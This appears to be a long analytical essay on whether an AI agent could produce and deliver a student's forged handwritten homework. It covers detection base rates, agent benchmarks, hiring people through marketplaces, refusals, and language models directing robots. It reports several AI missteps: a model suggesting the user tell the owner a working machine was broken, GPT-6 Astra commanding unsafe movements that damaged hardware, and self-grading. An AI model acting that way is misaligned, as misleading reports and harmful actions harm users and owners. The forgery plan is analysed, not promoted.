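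The results don't show how well examiners would detect a forgery, because none of the writers was trying to imitate anyone and no machine was involved. A mathematics teacher with 30 pages to mark lacks the examiners' training and time, but may have many more known samples of the student's handwriting, including some that the student wrote in class.

A school could also try automatic detectors. *MSF-DiffDet* (Liang, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes one that looks for irregularities in the strokes and in the fine texture of the image. It classified 93.49% of images correctly when the fakes came from a generator it had trained on. When it was set to wrongly flag genuine writing and miss fakes at the same rate, that rate was about 10%. In a class with 27 honest students, that would mean nearly three false accusations per assignment.

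The detector was less accurate on samples from generators it hadn't been trained on. In the strictest test, Liang and colleagues trained it on one generator and tested it on another, with different writers in each set. Given a random fake and a random genuine sample, it would have picked out the fake about 85% of the time.

Liang and colleagues also discuss an earlier detector that was right about 90% of the time. It seems to have relied mainly on traces of ink and scanning in the genuine samples, so it was partly separating scans of paper from computer-made pictures. That doesn't help detect a plotter's page, which has real ink on paper. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) found that general-purpose image detectors were much less accurate on AI-generated documents than on AI-generated pictures of other things.

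Another way to detect machine handwriting is to examine how the pen moved. *Telling Human and Machine Handwriting Apart* (Leiva, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies handwriting movements from ten public datasets and imitations by seven kinds of software. This approach could suit homework done with a stylus on a tablet, which can record every movement, but a sheet of paper has no such recording.

Some current signs of forgery may also disappear as generators improve. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) found that traditional examination could identify grounds for rejecting AI-made signatures. But most of those grounds came from the forgeries' poor visual quality, which the researchers expect could improve.

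### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly perceptive teacher who flags a page as machine-made can be wrong nearly as often as right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a class hands in 30 pages, three of them machine-made, and the teacher flags 60% of the machine-made pages and 5% of the honest ones. On average, this gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 correct flags and 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 false ones, so only about 57% of the flags are right.

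In general, the share of flags that are right is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of pages that are machine-made, s is the share of machine-made pages that the teacher flags, and f is the share of honest pages that the teacher flags. In the example, p is 0.1, s is 0.6 and f is 0.05.

How often a flag is right depends a great deal on p, which the teacher doesn't know. If only one page in the class is machine-made, 29% of the flags are right. If 15 pages are, 92% of the flags are right, even though the teacher's judgment is equally good in both cases.

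Real error rates could be worse than the invented ones. The experienced teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment attributed 37.8% of AI essays and 27.0% of student essays to AI. In the same class, those rates would produce about 1.1 correct flags and 7.3 false ones, so only about 13% of the flags would be right. That figure is probably too low for ordinary marking, because the teachers in the experiment had to classify every essay and risked nothing by suspecting a student.

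An automatic detector's false-positive rate on honest work may not be better than the invented 5%. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector attributed 6.6% of the control group's text to AI. The researchers say some of this may reflect real AI use, so the false-positive rate could be lower. The 6.6% is also a share of text, not of essays.

False flags also accumulate over a term. If each of 20 assignments carries an independent 5% risk, an honest student has a 64% chance of getting at least one false flag. The risks probably aren't independent, because a student whose handwriting varies a lot, or who learned a different method at a previous school, may attract suspicion repeatedly. The teacher could easily mistake these repeated flags for stronger evidence of cheating.

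### When the teacher suspects something

A suspicious teacher may still do nothing, because suspicion is hard to turn into proof. If a student copies an essay from a website, the teacher can find the original, but a chatbot's answer may exist nowhere else. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this may partly explain why the Reading markers flagged so few answers. Some of them put exam questions into ChatGPT and compared its answers with the ones they suspected, but the university didn't treat this as proof of misconduct. Scarfe and colleagues report that GPTZero, a company that makes an AI detector, said the detector's results "should not be used to punish students".

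Strange handwriting can also have an innocent explanation. Hicklin and colleagues list the pen, the surface, and the writer's mood, medication and handwriting maturity among the things that can change it. A ninth-grader who did the worksheet on a bus could produce a page that looks like someone else's. Even if the student didn't write it, the teacher would still have to establish whether another person or a machine did. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) warns that overconfident teachers may accuse students unjustly, which could do more harm than missing one forged worksheet.

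The teacher can often learn more by comparing the page with the student's other work. In *Can English teachers detect AI?* (2026), an informal test by the student newspaper IHS Voice, most of the three teachers identified the essay written entirely by AI. One said she also checks whether a student's writing matches their level on i-Ready, a school assessment program. A mismatch wouldn't show who did the homework, since a parent or tutor may have helped.

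Some teachers assume from the start that their students use AI. *The End of Homework?* (Toppo, 2026) describes Al Rabanera, a mathematics teacher in Fullerton, California, who tells each new class that he knows they are using it. This lets him discuss AI without accusing anybody, but he still needs a way to find out what each student can do.

The most direct check is to have students write by hand under supervision. Scarfe and colleagues report that many institutions have returned to in-person exams because of AI. Ten minutes of algebra on paper in class tests whether a student can solve such problems alone and under time pressure. It also gives the teacher a sample of the student's real handwriting and mistakes. It can't establish who wrote last week's homework, and a nervous or slow student may do worse than at home.

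Classwork can also reveal a problem that doesn't show in homework marks. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on research involving more than 26,000 high school students in China. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought the students were improving. InnerDrive's *AI in Education* (2026), a newsletter for schools, advises teachers to connect homework with classwork and not to rely on detection tools. If the teacher opens the next lesson with a problem like number 4, the students who learned something from the worksheet have an advantage, regardless of who or what helped them.

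Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend adding oral examinations to written assignments to check whether students understand what they handed in. The ninth-grader's teacher could ask how the student got (3, 22) as the highest point of the curve in problem 4. A student who squares numbers that way will probably explain the step and repeat the mistake, while one who never read the page may not know where the 22 came from. But the question tests understanding more than authorship. A student could study the AI's answer beforehand and explain it well, and an honest student could forget everything when asked.

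## Can one AI agent carry the whole job through without help?

An agent that is good at every stage can still fail, because all seven stages have to go right on the same assignment. In the tool-chain reading, the student can catch mistakes between stages, but an agent working alone has to catch them itself. It also has to find a way to get ink onto paper.

### How errors multiply

If the stages succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is the product of each stage's chance of success. With seven stages that each work 95% of the time, that is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. At 99% each, it is about 93%.

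Both figures assume that the agent never catches a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices 80% of its failures and tries the stage once more, with the same 95% chance of success. Each stage then works with probability

s + (1 − s)ds = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

where s is the chance of success on one try and d is the share of failures that the agent notices. Seven such stages succeed about 92% of the time. Fairly good checking is therefore worth almost as much as cutting the failure rate of every stage from 5% to 1%.

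The agent can reread the photograph if an answer looks odd, or plot a new sheet if the first one smudges, but it can't retry the teacher's inspection by quietly replacing a page the teacher already doubts. With retries at only the first six stages, the overall success rate falls to 88%, assuming the teacher accepts 95% of the pages. If a teacher who knew the student's handwriting accepted only 60%, the whole job would succeed about 56% of the time.

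The stages aren't independent, because a dark, crooked photograph can spoil both the reading of the worksheet and the imitation of the handwriting. If seven stages each fail 5% of the time, the job succeeds 95% of the time when the failures always fall on the same assignments, and 65% of the time when no two ever do. Multiplying the seven success rates, which assumes the stages are independent, gives 70%. That is near the bottom of the range, so multiplying is often too pessimistic about the whole job.

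It is too optimistic about second tries, though. If the agent read a faint 2 as a 4 because tidy answers are more common in its training, it will probably read a 4 again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

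An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt would complete 75% of tasks if it retried each failure once. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has a 50% chance on the rest. It would still succeed on half of its first tries, but retries could help only with the last group, so retrying each failure once would raise the total to only 58%.

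### How long a task can an agent manage?

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the same work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

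An agent with a two-hour horizon typically works for much less than two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the new horizon estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the old margins of error, so the measure seems fairly stable.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's current tasks aren't long enough to measure much beyond that, so it warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

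A 50% success rate is poor for homework, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. That rate is invented, but the actual curve has this general form. An agent with even odds on 16-hour tasks would have odds of 2 to 1 on eight-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on four-hour tasks. It would have a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks could distort them.

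A ninth-grader might need an hour for the worksheet, far less than 16 hours, and most of that hour is a series of short tasks. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same rule nine algebra problems are nine short tasks. The longer task is to keep the page consistent, so that the handwriting, methods and habitual mistakes look like the same student's from the first line to the last.

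METR's tasks are also cleaner than homework, with complete instructions and a success test that a computer can apply. In METR's earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole, the way a teacher looks at a page, instead of by an automatic check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so success with software is weak evidence about handwriting.

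### Half-finished work on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on work closer to the computer side of the homework job. Its 108 office, creative and technical tasks run on an ordinary desktop with working copies of email, banking and other websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It follows a tutorial, takes the right amount from messy receipts, looks up orders in an email account and a bank account, and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should contain. Some of the records also conflict, and the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another language model. The homework job has similar difficulties, because the student's habits are in old pages and the teacher might send the class a correction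 after the agent has started.

The benchmark scores the final result against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. An agent completes a task only if it satisfies all of them, but it earns partial credit for satisfying some. In the table, the first three models could give several commands at once, while the other two gave one at a time.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
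|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |

The same Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the first OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes. Task length explains only part of the drop, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed just 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model the researchers plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

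The gap between the first two columns is another case where successes are not independent. If Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently 55% of the time, its chance of completing a task with 27 of them would have been less than one in a million. It must have passed every checkpoint on some tasks and failed a good number on many others.

The agents could click, type and write code well enough. They failed more often because they lost track of an instruction, missed a message that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. On the worksheet, such an agent might solve all nine problems correctly and then also answer problem 7.

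Agents also spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing errors. This suggests that it's generous to assume an agent catches 80% of its failures, though the figure doesn't measure how many errors the agents noticed. Noticing a problem doesn't always prevent it. One agent found that its computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

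Partial credit would overstate how useful a homework agent is. If a system read, solved, phrased and wrote out the whole worksheet but left the page in the plotter, it would earn most of the marks on a checklist, yet the student would have nothing to hand in. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit while completing fewer tasks.

Later scores on the same tasks are therefore not always comparable with the original ones. *LongHorizon-Harness* (August 2026) reports both full completion and partial credit, but only its full-completion score measures the same thing as the 20.6%. Its agent could also run typed commands in a separate channel, whereas the main agents in the original test worked through the screen, and its simulated user was a different language model. A higher score could come from better tools, an easier conversation partner or a better agent. Models released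 since June probably do better than the ones in the table, but only a full-completion score under the original conditions would show by how much.

### Ordering the ink

An agent without a plotter can pay someone who has one. Handwrytten, whose robots write cards with real pens, has an integration that lets AI assistants such as Claude order a card and have it mailed. According to Futurism, customers can also pay a one-time fee to have the robots write in the customer's own handwriting.

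ClawPlot is more flexible because it lets an agent submit a drawing as an SVG file, a common format for lines and curves. The agent pays online, and ClawPlot uses a plotter to draw the file in ink on heavyweight paper, then mails the page. HandwritingAgent also stores its strokes as curves, so an agent could probably convert a page of forged algebra to SVG and order a copy in ink.

These are the sellers' own descriptions, and neither product is meant for school. Handwrytten produces cards and ClawPlot sells art, and a sheet of art paper would look odd in a pile of lined homework. Mail delivery is a bigger obstacle, since a page ordered in the evening won't reach the student by 8:30 the next morning. Still, these services show that an agent with a payment card can get a machine elsewhere to write with a pen, without owning or controlling a robot.

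### Hiring a person

An agent can also hire a person to do what it can't. The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year shop lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The company signed the lease itself. Luna then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to a company account quoted by the trade news site blooloop. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, citing the company's blog, reports that Luna also found painters on Yelp and contacted them.

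People do the physical work at San Francisco's AI-run store. Attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna, the AI that runs the store, hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

The workers also caught the agents' mistakes. KTVU mentions muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders at Luna's shop. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona then suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that they would probably explode.

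A hired person can therefore improve an agent's chances by doing more than they were hired to do. Someone paid to copy out the ninth-grader's answers might notice that problem 7 should be blank, or that the old pages are in pencil. The result would be better, but the agent would deserve less of the credit.

Luna and Mona had a company's support and weeks to find staff. An agent with one evening would need a marketplace such as RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Agents can search for workers, post jobs and arrange payment through a software connection. At the launch, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. RentAHuman claims to have more than 787,000 worker profiles.

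There is much less evidence that agents hire people there than one would expect from those profile numbers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. Requesters had posted 99 through software channels and the rest through the website. People can use software channels too, so autonomous agents didn't necessarily post those 99. One account, "Clawdia", had posted an urgent physical delivery, which the homework job would also need on the morning the homework is due, but the researchers couldn't rule out that a human ran the account.

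It is also unclear how many of the tasks anyone carried out. The marketplace listed 37 as completed but recorded no worker for 35 of them. One of the researchers tried a small task that involved following an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined bounty listings again on May 31. After he removed advertisements and other non-tasks, 779 listings remained, almost all from the same marketplace. About 48.5% required physical action, and 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof. The sites' labels attributed 72 listings to an agent or bot and 676 to a human. However, requesters can supply these labels themselves, and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The study covers what people asked for, so it can't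 show whether any agent received finished work.

A photograph would let a homework agent check the copied page before the worker delivered it. If the page had mistakes, the agent could ask for a new copy, if the worker was willing to write it again. The worker might also decline to forge a child's homework at all.

Agents can also involve people without hiring them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes agents that ask a person for missing information, a password, approval or a physical job. The ninth-grader's agent might ask which pen to use and then ask for the password to the class website. Answering those questions doesn't complete a stage for the agent, so the job could still count as end to end. It couldn't count if the student loads the paper and carries the page to school. Whether a stranger whom the agent found and paid counts as help depends on whether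 the system boundary includes that person.

### Would the agent agree to do it?

A developer's rules can stop an agent that has all the necessary skills. OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023 prohibited plagiarism and academic dishonesty, but that summer the company's GPT-4 wrote all 63 exam answers that Scarfe and colleagues submitted at Reading. A written policy restricts the user, and the model can help enforce it only if the request reveals the user's purpose. An exam question alone doesn't reveal it, because a student who is revising could send the same question as one who is cheating.

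An agent that receives the ninth-grader's whole request has every reason to recognise cheating, because the request asks for a page that looks like the student's own and for delivery to the teacher. A student who uses separate tools can ask one program to solve nine problems and another to write some text in the style of a sample, without mentioning a teacher to either. A single agent is therefore more likely to refuse than separate tools are, even if the same model does the work in both cases.

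No published test seems to measure how often current agents refuse a request like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent receives 100 such requests, refuses 40, and produces an acceptable page for 30 of the remaining 60. A student would then have a 30% chance of getting an acceptable page. The agent's 50% success rate when it tries is a better estimate of its ability, though the assignments it refused might have been easier or harder than the others.

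Refusals can also be partial. An agent might explain the algebra but decline to imitate the handwriting, or write out the page but decline to deliver it, so a tester would have to record refusals at each stage.

An honest request could help separate the agent's willingness from its ability. The head of a school and the student could consent to an experiment, and the instruction to the agent could mention their consent. The teacher would have to stay unaware, as the markers at Reading did. If the agent then did work it had refused before, the earlier refusal was not due to a lack of skill.

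### From worksheet to inked page

No published demonstration seems to show a single agent turning a photographed worksheet into an inked page in the student's handwriting, let alone one that a teacher accepted. In the closest cases, Devadath had to give his machine the text and turn its pages, the TikTok user had to copy ChatGPT's answers into the program that moved the pen, and Google's image generator produced only a picture.

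An agent could probably already solve the problems, run HandwritingAgent's public code on the old pages, convert the strokes into plotter commands and start the machine. This is a guess based on what each part can do separately, and the agents in OSWorld also had working parts but usually failed to finish. An agent could also control a robot instead of the plotter. *Words to World* (2026) is a benchmark of how reliably agents complete physical tasks.

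A plotter can't sense the page, so the agent would also need a camera above the paper to compare the finished sheet with the planned strokes and find any gaps where the pen had skipped. If it found one, it would need a clean sheet to redo the page. A student who had clamped only one sheet in place before going to bed would have to load another in the morning before the agent could try again.

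## How well do language models direct a body in the physical world?

An agent that could direct a robot could have it load another sheet into the plotter instead of waiting until morning for a person to do it. The agent would have to find the paper using only a camera, choose the right steps, and check that the new sheet was under the pen.

A robot may drop a cup because its hand is clumsy or because its plan is bad. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model a body that already moves competently. The model receives images from the body's camera and selects the next action, while something else handles balance, grip or steering. Most of the remaining failures then come from the model's perception and planning.

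### Making coffee with a person as the robot

A human body is more capable than any available robot. In 2025, after reading that robots still couldn't pass the coffee test, which requires going into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, a man in London acted as the robot in his own flat. He sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 photographs from his phone and followed its written instructions.

Claude had trouble directing a man to the kitchen. It sent him towards a doorway where it reported a white appliance, but he thought the object was a lab coat hanging on a door. The room was the living room, which Claude called a bedroom. A reader of the man's account later argued that Claude had meant a different doorway, with the fridge just visible through it. The man doubted this, but the instruction was still a problem because two people read it differently.

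In the kitchen, Claude called a saucepan a kettle and a blue Thermos mug a black French press. It identified some cocoa powder as instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee was right beside it, but it asked for another photo before he used the powder. Later it said the saucepan was on the back right burner when the pan was at the front, so he lit the back burner and moved the pan himself. He had also taken a break of several days, and Claude's replies didn't account for how much the kitchen had changed in that time.

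He owned a kettle, but it stood on a counter that none of the photos showed, and Claude never asked for a view of the whole room. He noticed that Claude tended to rely on what it had already seen. A person walking into a kitchen can easily glance over every counter, but Claude had to request another photo for each extra look.

He ended up with a mug of black coffee after helping at several points. Another reader counted three mistakes that would have ended the attempt without that help, and used them for a rough estimate of Claude's time horizon. If a person needs about 7 minutes for the job, that is one such mistake every 2.3 minutes. Assuming mistakes arrive at a steady rate, the chance of getting through t minutes without one is

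e^(−t/2.3)

which falls to 50% at 2.3 × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. Three mistakes in one kitchen are very little data, and the 95% range runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

Several people tried other models at home. One said that Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes, in an apartment smaller and tidier than the London flat. Another reported that GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one plausible mistake, which was not saying to open the kettle before filling it, but that kitchen was next to the entrance, so the model didn't have to find it. A third said that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly. One of the models repeatedly told the person to press something that wasn't the espresso machine's power button, then suggested telling the owner the machine was broken. These are single trials in different kitchens, and each person judged their own, so they can't show which model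 is best.

A human guide might also struggle to direct someone from still photographs. One reader, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, once told someone to check that the cables were connected. It took them 20 minutes to discover that one of the three cables was missing. He guessed that a moderately skilled person would do better than Claude, but by less than people expect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

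### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, the company that put Luna and Mona in charge of a shop and a café, ran a test with a human comparison. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave language models control of a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot has a tray, a camera and a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light. Its own software maps the office, plans routes and avoids obstacles. The model chooses among simple actions such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, waiting and messaging the staff. The robot has no arms, so people have to load and unload the tray.

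The researchers first tried "pass the butter" as one long job, but the models failed so early that the later steps went untested. They then divided it into five subtasks and kept a version of the whole job as a sixth:

- **Search:** drive from the charging dock to the exit and find the packages that have arrived there.
- **Infer:** say which package probably contains butter. One paper bag has a snowflake and the words "keep refrigerated" on it.
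- **Absence:** bring the butter to someone who is no longer at the desk marked on the map, notice this, and ask or look elsewhere.
- **Wait:** stay until the person confirms having taken the butter, then return to the dock.
- **Plan:** reach the kitchen in moves of no more than 4 metres each.
- **Whole job:** collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock, all within 15 minutes and with no limit on the length of a move.

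Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people used a web page to steer the same robot with the same tools, and they didn't know the tasks or the layout of the office beforehand.

| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Whole job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
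| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The ranking of the models means little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12 successes out of 30 and Claude Opus 4.1 had 11. The gap between the models and the people is far too large to be due to the small sample. People had one weak score, for waiting, but its value is uncertain because the paper gives 67% in its results and 50% in its list of limitations. Sharrock and colleagues say this score shows that their messaging set-up was difficult even for people.

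Some scores are misleading without the logs. The researchers attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on planning to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls, and after enough failed moves the robot had sometimes drifted around the corner and come within 4 metres of its goal. Opus 4.1 scored zero on identifying the butter bag partly because it was cautious. In one run, it picked out the right bag in its notes but wanted a better view. The robot turned too far, turned back too far, and lost sight of the packages, and the model gave up without answering. Under pass-or-fail scoring, that counts the same as confidently naming the wrong package.

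The models did worst on the two social subtasks. No model noticed the missing person in any of 30 attempts. On the waiting task, Grok 4 once announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking it. Opus 4.1 managed one proper handover, telling the person that the robot would leave once they had taken the butter.

Training a model for robots didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had adapted for reasoning about physical scenes, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. It failed three of its five attempts at the whole job because it produced too many clarifying questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, though, because Google hasn't specified which model it adapted, and Gemini ER's speed suggests it was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

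The models could also fail to recover when the equipment broke. During early development, the robot's dock malfunctioned while its battery was running low, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to dock over and over. Its output turned into pages of fake error messages, theatre reviews and a musical about docking. Newer models didn't do this when the researchers tried to provoke the same behavior.

No rerun of Butter-Bench with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Its scores therefore describe models that are at least a year old.

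### Robots with people behind them

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude could help people who were new to robotics (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot and one day to make it fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both finished, the Claude team needed about half the time.

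Much of that advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information it found online, dropped the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. People on both teams still did much of the work. They chose between approaches, ran the code and, in the earlier phases, steered the robot. They also made mistakes. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

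People did much less in the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds for four tasks that had taken the earlier teams 181 and 361 minutes. A year before, Opus 4.1 had got stuck connecting to the robot.

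Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People who steered by hand had learned to nudge the ball gently and correct each error as it appeared, and one researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to do it. The speed record is therefore for writing software that operates a robot. All the comparisons come from the company that sells the model.

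A robot arm at the University of Edinburgh can find and handle the objects it needs to make coffee, according to the university's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025). The arm, which has seven movable joints, interprets a verbal request, searches a kitchen for a mug and works out how to open drawers with mechanisms it hasn't encountered before. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio, and can adjust if someone moves the mug.

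*Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose actions are planned by GPT-4. The software retrieves examples from a knowledge base and uses them to build a plan that responds to what the camera and force sensors detect. The examples come from earlier engineering work, and whether they count as help depends on whether the knowledge base is considered part of the system. The robot also started in a kitchen, whereas the man in London had to be guided to his. In the university's photograph, the arm pours water into a cup that a person is holding, so people may have taken part in some demonstrations.

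### The robot as one more tool

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that a general language model may soon operate robots the way it already uses a web browser or a calculator. Isola describes this as Claude acting as the puppeteer of a robot body. The model runs in a data centre, receives the robot's sensor readings over the internet and sends back commands, without being retrained for each machine. A manufacturer could connect an existing robot with a software update, so the ability could spread much faster than robots that run their own specially trained models.

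Isola's essay reports no experiment but cites recent demonstrations by others, including Anthropic. He says that the model's thinking and the internet connection both add delays between commands, and that the approach may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. Robots controlled by a language model are still far less capable than dedicated systems, he says, though he expects the delays and unreliability can be overcome.

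In the most demanding version, which *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) calls direct robot control, the model receives the instruction, the current camera image and a record of what has happened so far, and writes the next movement as numbers. The robot carries it out, the model gets a new image, and the cycle repeats. The language model writes these numbers the same way it writes any other text, unlike the models covered in the next section, which developers train to output movements.

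One demonstration Isola cites shows how much a model's performance depends on its connection to the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic and its competitors on several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. When the models directly controlled an arm in a simulated kitchen, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a small red cross on the camera image and ask what was there and how far away it was.

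Legged robots are even harder to control because they fall over while the model is generating its next command. Balancing one in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one every two seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands, so their results show what the models could do if they were much faster.

Newer models do better with robot arms. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models control a pair of real robot arms by specifying where each gripper should go, at what angle and how far open. Each model got 20 tries at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls, sorting objects and putting the cap on a pen, with up to 40 actions per try. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, with partial credit for each stage they reached, and complete successes were fairly rare.

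That partial credit may be too high, because GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded every trial from video, including its own, and a stage counted even if the robot later undid it. Leet and colleagues calculate that scores doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. That rate could last about two more months at most, because a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum.

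Results vary widely with the controls a model is given. Leet and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Astra could also write programs to move the arms. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. A third team had to stop testing Astra on real arms after 33 recorded trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. *VIA* (2026), which lets ordinary coding agents operate a robot through a visual interface, reports success rates of 38%, 73% and 100% with three OpenAI models of increasing strength. The studies used different tasks, so the 100% doesn't contradict Leet and colleagues' 48%.

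Such tests now require the model to decide exactly where to put the gripper, while the robot's software works out the joint angles. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored instruction following and general manipulation separately, mostly in simulation. Astra got 99% for following instructions, such as picking up the right block, and 46% for general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and opening doors. All four models in the study scored lower on manipulation than on following instructions.

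### Which mistakes have become rarer?

Models now seem to choose the wrong object much less often, at least in tidy scenes. Three of the four models in Huang and colleagues' test scored above 95% on following instructions that identified an object by a property such as colour, size or type. Berman and colleagues found that older Claude models did better when a written description replaced the camera image, while newer ones did slightly worse. This suggests that the newer models get more from the image.

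Models have more trouble in a cluttered kitchen, as the mixed reports about coffee show, or when the camera image is poor. When Huang and colleagues simulated dropped frames, a partly covered lens and noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 77 percentage points, Astra's by 32 and Claude Opus 5.5's by 20. Reflections can also mislead a model. When Berman and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 Fast to walk a robot dog to a table, it steered the dog toward the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

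Newer models are also better at checking whether an action worked. In Leet and colleagues' test, the bowls were too wide to grip around the outside, so the robot had to pinch the thin wall. The gripper's sensor gave nearly the same reading with or without a bowl, so lifting was the only reliable check. The stronger models consistently lifted to check, while the weaker ones often misread the sensor and tried again to grip a bowl they already held. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, and none of the four weaker ones succeeded in more than 25%.

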